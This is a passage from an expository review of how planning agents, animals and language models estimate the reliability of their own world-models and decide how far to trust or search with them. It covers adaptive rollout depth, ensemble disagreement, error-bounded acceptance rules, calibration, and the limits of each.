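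Because K is unknown, the agent can't stop at a fixed error. Instead, it averages the estimates for all values of h up to a maximum, giving less weight to those with more accumulated error. With a maximum of five steps and a perfect simulator, the average depth is 2.5 steps. At the setting used in the experiments, and ignoring discounting, an error of 0.01 per step lowers the average depth to about 0.6 steps, and an error of 0.05 lowers it almost to zero.

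Xiao and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn where to search deeply in a maze of four rooms, with a simulator that was perfect in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. The agent learned to use almost no simulation in the fourth room and more in the others. It learned to reach the goal reliably much sooner than an agent without a simulator, while an agent that always simulated five steps never settled on a good policy. Adapting the simulation depth also beat both alternatives for a simulated vehicle in rooms with walls. The vehicle's simulator came from an open space, so it predicted ordinary motion well but collisions with walls badly.

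These simulators were fixed. When the simulator kept learning alongside the agent, adaptive depth brought no improvement, apparently because the error estimates lagged behind the changing simulator. Adaptive depth helped again when Xiao and colleagues trained the simulator on only the half of each data batch with the smallest estimated errors. The aim was to make the simulator good at the easy parts of the world and have the agent use it only there.

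An error map may also fail to carry over to a new task. After Xiao and colleagues moved the goal in the maze, a map that assumed the worst possible actions still sped up learning. Maps learned from the agent's own earlier behaviour helped less, and they did harm when the simulator ignored walls. The agent had learned where the simulator failed on its old routes, but the new goal required other routes.

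### Disagreement among several models

An agent can measure its simulator's error only on steps it has taken. For other steps, a common substitute is the disagreement within an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same task with different random samples of the data. Plentiful data push the models towards the same prediction, but their predictions diverge where data are missing, so disagreement is a sign of model uncertainty. Randomness in the world doesn't cause disagreement, since good models of a fair coin would all give heads a probability of 50%.

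A planner can use the disagreement as a penalty:

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

With λ = 1, a plan with a predicted reward of 10 and a disagreement of 4 loses to one with a predicted reward of 8 and a disagreement of 1.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) tested such a penalty on a simulated four-legged robot. Without it, the robot's policy earned more reward inside the learned simulator but visited states on which the models disagreed more. Raising λ narrowed the gap between the simulated reward and the reward under the robot's true dynamics. It also lowered the simulated reward, as expected from a more cautious policy.

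Their main experiment instead used disagreement to decide how far ahead a simulator should predict during training. The simulator had five prediction heads, small networks that shared most of their components. Training cut off each run of predictions once the heads' predictions differed by more than a set amount, so runs started short and lengthened as the simulator improved. This method matched the accuracy of training with constant 32-step runs after 72% fewer simulated steps. Its final error over 160 steps was also lower, at 0.39 compared with 0.43.

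Zymla and colleagues also recorded the run lengths that the method had chosen, then trained new simulators on the same schedule without measuring disagreement. These were just as accurate, so the benefit came from starting with short runs and moving to long ones, and disagreement was a convenient way to find a good schedule. The method also set one run length for a whole batch of data, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether disagreement can distinguish reliable states from unreliable ones.

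Something similar happened with robots that plan several movements at once and must decide how many to carry out before looking again. In *Commit While Futures Agree* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a robot proposes several action sequences and uses a learned simulator to predict where each one leads. It then carries out one of them until the point where the predicted futures start to diverge faster. On 24 simulated tasks, this raised one robot policy's success rate from 88.1% to 93.5%. But the original policy always carried out five movements before looking again, and changing that number to eight gave 92.9%. The remaining difference is about three successes in 480 attempts.

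Adaptive depth seems most useful when the model's reliability varies sharply from place to place, as it did by design in the maze with one bad room. Elsewhere, a well-chosen fixed depth is a strong competitor, so studies that compare adaptive depth only with a poorly chosen fixed depth will overstate its benefit.

### Acting only when the gain exceeds the possible error

When a plan fails, it would help to know whether the model was wrong or the agent used it badly. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent may never learn this if it only watches the results of its usual behaviour.

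Their proof uses an example similar to this one. A traveller can take road A, B or C. The traveller's model predicts that all three will fail, and the traveller compares only A and B, taking A if they look equally good. In fact A always fails, C always works, and nobody knows how often B works. If B always works, the fault is in the model, because the same traveller with an accurate model would have chosen B. If B never works, the fault is in the decision rule, because even with an accurate model the traveller would have ignored C. Since the traveller takes A every time, even ten thousand failures would look the same in both cases. The model also predicted each failure correctly, so checking it against past journeys would reveal no errors. Only an experiment, such as taking B on purpose many times, can show which case is true.

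General accuracy is also a poor guide to a particular choice because any error, however small, can reverse the ranking of two options that are close enough. Suppose A works 50% of the time and B 49.5%. If the model is right about A but estimates 50.5% for B, an error of one percentage point makes B look better. A model can also be completely wrong about something that doesn't affect the outcome, such as the colour of the next bus, and still rank every option correctly.

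Choosing the worse of two nearly equal options loses little, in this case half a percentage point. The possible loss is greater for long plans. If each step can earn a reward of at most 1, and the model's transition probabilities are off by at most one percentage point, the predicted advantage of one H-step plan over another can be wrong by up to H × (H − 1) × 0.01. For ten-step plans that is 0.9 out of a possible 10. For 100-step plans it is 99 out of a possible 100, so almost no predicted advantage would be large enough to trust. This is the worst case, in which every error favours the wrong plan.

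Zhu and colleagues therefore test each proposed use of the model separately. The agent has a reference behaviour, which is what it would do anyway, and switches to the model's proposal only if

predicted advantage − bound on model error − simulation error > 0

The simulation error arises because the agent estimates the advantage from a limited number of imagined runs. Suppose the model error could be as large as 5 minutes and the simulation error as large as 1 minute. The agent would adopt a new route with a predicted saving of 8 minutes. If the predicted saving were 4 minutes, it would keep its usual route but collect more evidence about the new one. It would ignore a predicted saving of half a minute. The agent rejects a proposal because the evidence for it is too weak, so a rejected proposal may still be good.

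In small simulated worlds with plans of up to 12 steps, accepting every predicted improvement made things worse in 5.1% of 11,520 cases. The rule reduced this to 0.3%.

They also tried the rule on language models that call software tools. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, first wrote a call. A second model, trained to predict what such calls would do, then proposed a revision, and the rule decided which version to keep. The table shows the share of requests completed correctly on three benchmarks.

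| When to accept the revision | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 69% | 65% | 56% | 63% |
| Always | 23% | 67% | 63% | 51% |
| If the second model's confidence is high | 35% | 89% | 82% | 69% |
| If its repeated answers agree | 46% | 97% | 97% | 80% |
| If it predicts any advantage | 65% | 95% | 94% | 85% |
| If the advantage exceeds both error terms | 78% | 99% | 98% | 92% |

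With the full rule, the small model beat GPT-6 Astra working alone, which averaged 85%. Most of the improvement over always accepting came from checking whether the revision was better than the original. The error terms added only seven percentage points on average, but they made the most difference on BFCL v4, where the second model was least reliable. There, accepting every revision predicted to be better was worse than never using the second model, and relying on the second model's confidence was far worse.

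For the full rule, Zhu and colleagues used the known answers to a fifth of each benchmark to estimate how large the second model's errors tended to be, whereas the confidence and agreement rules used fixed thresholds. Part of the difference between the rules therefore comes from having labelled cases from the same benchmark, which an agent in a new setting would not have.

### Counting the data behind a choice

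Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, also compare a predicted gain with a possible error, but much of their error term comes from counting data. Their method, CURE, is for simulators that generate a video of what would follow from an action. To compare the planner's choice with some other action, it calculates

certificate = predicted gain − model error × lack of support

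The model error is measured on recordings the simulator didn't train on. Lack of support measures how rarely the training data contain the actions being compared. If there are only two actions and one appears in a share p of the recordings, it equals √(1/p + 1/(1 − p)). That is 2.3 if the rarer action makes up 25% of the recordings, and 14.2 if it makes up 0.5%. With a model error of 0.1, the predicted gain would have to exceed 0.23 in the first case and 1.42 in the second, however confident the simulator is in its predictions.

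In a simulated task where a robot pushes a block, 22% of decisions passed the certificate's test. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the other decisions, on a scale where 0 is the best available action and 1 is the average for a random one. Choosing the same number of decisions by a standard measure of video quality would have selected worse decisions than it left out, with an average regret of 0.49 for those with the best videos and 0.26 for the rest.

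In the same task, the benefit of a wider search depended on the data. When 5% of the recordings departed from the robot's default action, considering 128 candidate actions instead of 16 cut the regret of one version of the simulator from 0.39 to 0.18. When only 0.5% did, the wider search didn't help, and the ordinary simulator's regret went from 0.75 to 0.77.

Each decision in these tests is a single action, so the results show how to limit a wide search but provide little evidence about long chains. The support measure also relies on an estimate of how the people or robots who made the recordings chose their actions, and that estimate can be wrong too.

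### Planning and habit in animals and people

An animal that has learned where food comes from can plan by working out what each action leads to, or it can follow a habit and repeat actions that were rewarded before. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposed that the brain runs both systems in parallel and follows the one whose estimate of an action's value is less uncertain.

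The planning system makes better use of scarce experience, because one new fact immediately changes the value of every action that leads to it. But a brain can't examine every branch of a large tree of possibilities, so the theory assumes that each step of search adds some noise. The habit system stores a single number for each action. It learns slowly, but looking up a number requires no search, so it adds almost no noise. Planning should therefore control behavior early in training, and habit should take over later for actions several steps away from the reward.

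Experiments with rats fit this fairly well. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever and then fetch food from a tray. They make the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness, and test whether the rat still presses the lever when no food comes. A planner should press less, because pressing leads to food it no longer wants. Moderately trained rats do press less, but after long training with one lever and one food, rats press much as before. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to the change even after long training. According to the theory, this is because they have less experience with each action, so the habit system's estimates remain uncertain.

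The theory also predicts that going to the tray, the last step before the food, should remain under the control of planning. The evidence for this is weaker, because in the main experiment the effect was significant only when Daw and colleagues combined rats with brain lesions and healthy rats. The rat data also don't measure the noise that the theory assumes in each step of search.

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty, in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning* (2014), looked in people's brains for the arbitration between planning and habit. They varied how well each system could solve parts of a task, and found activity in the prefrontal cortex that tracked the reliability of each system's predictions. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, a later brain-imaging study, found such signals again on both sides of the lower prefrontal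 cortex. Activity there most closely matched the higher of the two systems' reliabilities at each moment.

Brain scans show that the activity correlates with reliability, but not that either one controls the choice of strategy. Effort may also affect that choice. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* found that damage to the ventral striatum, a part of the brain, made monkeys favour the simpler of two strategies and respond faster. The study suggests that the monkeys may have been avoiding effort rather than weighing the strategies badly. An agent that plans less in some situations may likewise be saving effort, regardless of what it has learned about its model.

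People's planning depth changes with experience. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), Bas van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a search program to people's moves in a version of four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board, and found that players looked further ahead as they became more skilled. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, which used it with patients.

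Newcomers seem to behave differently. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares a model of an expert, which searches about five moves ahead, with a model of a newcomer, which searches less far and evaluates positions more crudely. It would make sense for people to search deeply only once they can tell good positions from bad ones, because a deep search gains little if they misjudge the positions it reaches. But experts may also search more deeply just because practice makes search easier.

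*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) points to a simpler influence on depth, the number of steps a problem requires. People attempted puzzles that required planning between one and eight steps ahead. In all eight groups of puzzles, the program that best matched their first attempts planned exactly as far as the puzzle required. These studies don't show whether people would also plan less far where their model was unreliable, since players of such games know the rules.

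### Language models that estimate their own reliability

A language model that could tell which of its answers were doubtful could check those and build on the rest. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, found that on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions, the probabilities large models gave their answers closely matched how often the answers were right. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of question, but were less well calibrated there.

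Current models still differ widely in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this rate on questions that a model can't answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

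Those figures describe behaviour and don't measure calibration. A model with perfectly calibrated confidence would still guess every time if its training rewarded right answers and never penalized wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses w points, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds w/(1 + w). With w = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with w = 9 it is 90%. The penalty should be high for a step that a long chain depends on.

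Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state their confidence with each answer and added a Brier score for that confidence to the usual reward. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on questions unlike those in training. Ordinary training, which rewards only correctness, made calibration worse.

A model's confidence can also guide where it spends computation. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu and colleagues (2025) have a model attempt a problem many times and filter out attempts in which its confidence in the words it generates drops too low. On the 2025 AIME, the method reached up to 99.9% accuracy and generated up to 84.7% less text than finishing every attempt.

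But thinking longer doesn't resolve every doubt. In the study by Pan and colleagues, where the evidence for many choices lay in later work, extra reasoning barely helped. A model facing such a choice needs to run a test or wait for results, so it would have to estimate both how uncertain it is and whether more reasoning could reduce that uncertainty.

### When the reliability estimate is wrong

All these methods rely on an estimate of reliability, whether an error map, a disagreement or a stated confidence, that is itself part of the agent's world-model. This estimate can be wrong, especially where data are missing. A search will then favour plans whose value the agent overestimates and whose uncertainty it underestimates.

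A heavier penalty for uncertainty doesn't solve this. Suppose an agent compares 10,000 plans that are all worth nothing, and its estimate of each plan's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The agent estimates that standard deviation correctly for 9,900 plans but puts it at 1 for the other 100. It scores each plan by subtracting some multiple of the estimated standard deviation from the estimated value, then picks the plan with the highest score.

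| Multiple subtracted | Average best score, uncertainty correct | Average best score, uncertainty underrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28.5 | 24.1 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 23.1 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 21.1 |

The winner usually comes from the large group when the penalty is light, but under a heavy penalty the agent rejects nearly all the plans whose uncertainty it has judged correctly and picks one of the 100 it has misjudged. That plan still appears to be worth about 21, so an even heavier penalty would achieve very little.

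The experiments with CURE give some support to this worry. Across four tasks, with 5% of recordings departing from the default action, a rule that penalised the spread among one simulator's imagined outcomes had an average regret of 0.28, slightly worse than the ordinary planner's 0.26. A penalty based on ten separate simulators lowered regret to 0.24, and CURE lowered it to 0.18. In the block-pushing task, Kim and colleagues compared ways of choosing 300 new recordings when data on the needed actions were scarcest. Choosing the actions on which the simulator was most uncertain reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.38, which was no better than recording more of the robot's usual behaviour. Choosing the actions that the data lacked reduced it to 0.29.

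### Checking against the world

The most direct reply to the objection is to test the model against something outside it, which can remove the problem completely in a small enough world. Zhu and colleagues describe an audit in which the agent tries every action in every state many times and calculates how far the true probabilities could be from the ones it observed. If those limits hold, they hold for every plan at once. A search can then examine any number of plans, because choosing a plan that looks good can't take it outside the limits.

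Certification requires a lot of data. Consider a world with 16 states, four actions and known rewards. By their formula, the agent would need about 250,000 trials to certify with 95% confidence every four-step plan whose advantage, after allowing for the model's actual error, is at least 30% of the maximum possible reward. For 12-step plans, it would need about 3.4 million. Halving the advantage to be detected quadruples both figures. However, the formula is conservative, and the agent can reuse one audit for any number of later decisions. In a smaller example, a single audit of 664 trials was enough for 200 decisions, which would have required 350,400 trials if the agent had tested each one afresh.

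An agent in a world as large as a city cannot check its model in every situation, and some actions are too dangerous to try. It can therefore check only selected cases, and it has to use the model to select them.

### Held-out calibration and its limits

A response that takes fewer resources is to calibrate the reliability estimate on cases the agent has not learned from. The agent takes some past proposals with known results and records how far its error estimate fell below the actual error in each. It then adds a high percentile of these shortfalls, such as the 95th, to every later estimate. With the 95th percentile, the actual error will exceed the corrected estimate at most about 5% of the time, provided later proposals come from the same source as the earlier ones. This works even if the original estimate was poor, but a poor estimate leads to a wide margin, so the agent approves few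 plans. Zhu and colleagues used this method in the tool-calling test.

The 5% is an average over all proposals, including those the agent rejects. If the agent accepts 10% of proposals and all the failures are among them, half of the accepted ones could have a larger error than the agent allowed for. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. For the same reason, a traveller whose estimates are perfectly calibrated overall can be badly wrong about the fastest route.

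The guarantee also depends on how the agent finds its proposals. If an agent calibrates its estimates while comparing ten plans at a time and then starts comparing ten thousand, its proposals will include stranger plans than the ones it calibrated on. It therefore needs new tests to justify a deeper search.

### Staying near known cases

The third reply is to keep the search where there is data. CURE requires a larger predicted gain for rarer actions, and Xiao and colleagues' agent falls back on its learned value estimates where the simulator is poor. Neither method needs an exact estimate of the model's error in unfamiliar places.

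This limits what the agent can find. In the block-pushing task, CURE certified 37% of decisions when a quarter of the recordings departed from the default action, but only 4% when one in 200 did. An agent that accepted only certified decisions would rarely do anything new. The penalties that developers use against reward-model overoptimization have the same drawback.

Familiarity is also hard to measure. The data may contain many situations that look like the current one but differ in the detail that matters. Ring-shaped groups in Go consist of mostly ordinary arrangements of stones, so they would probably have scored as familiar on a measure based only on small patches of the board.

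An agent can widen the familiar region by trying actions missing from its data, as CURE does when it collects new recordings. This suits a robot pushing blocks, which loses little if an attempt fails, but not an agent whose first attempt has to succeed.
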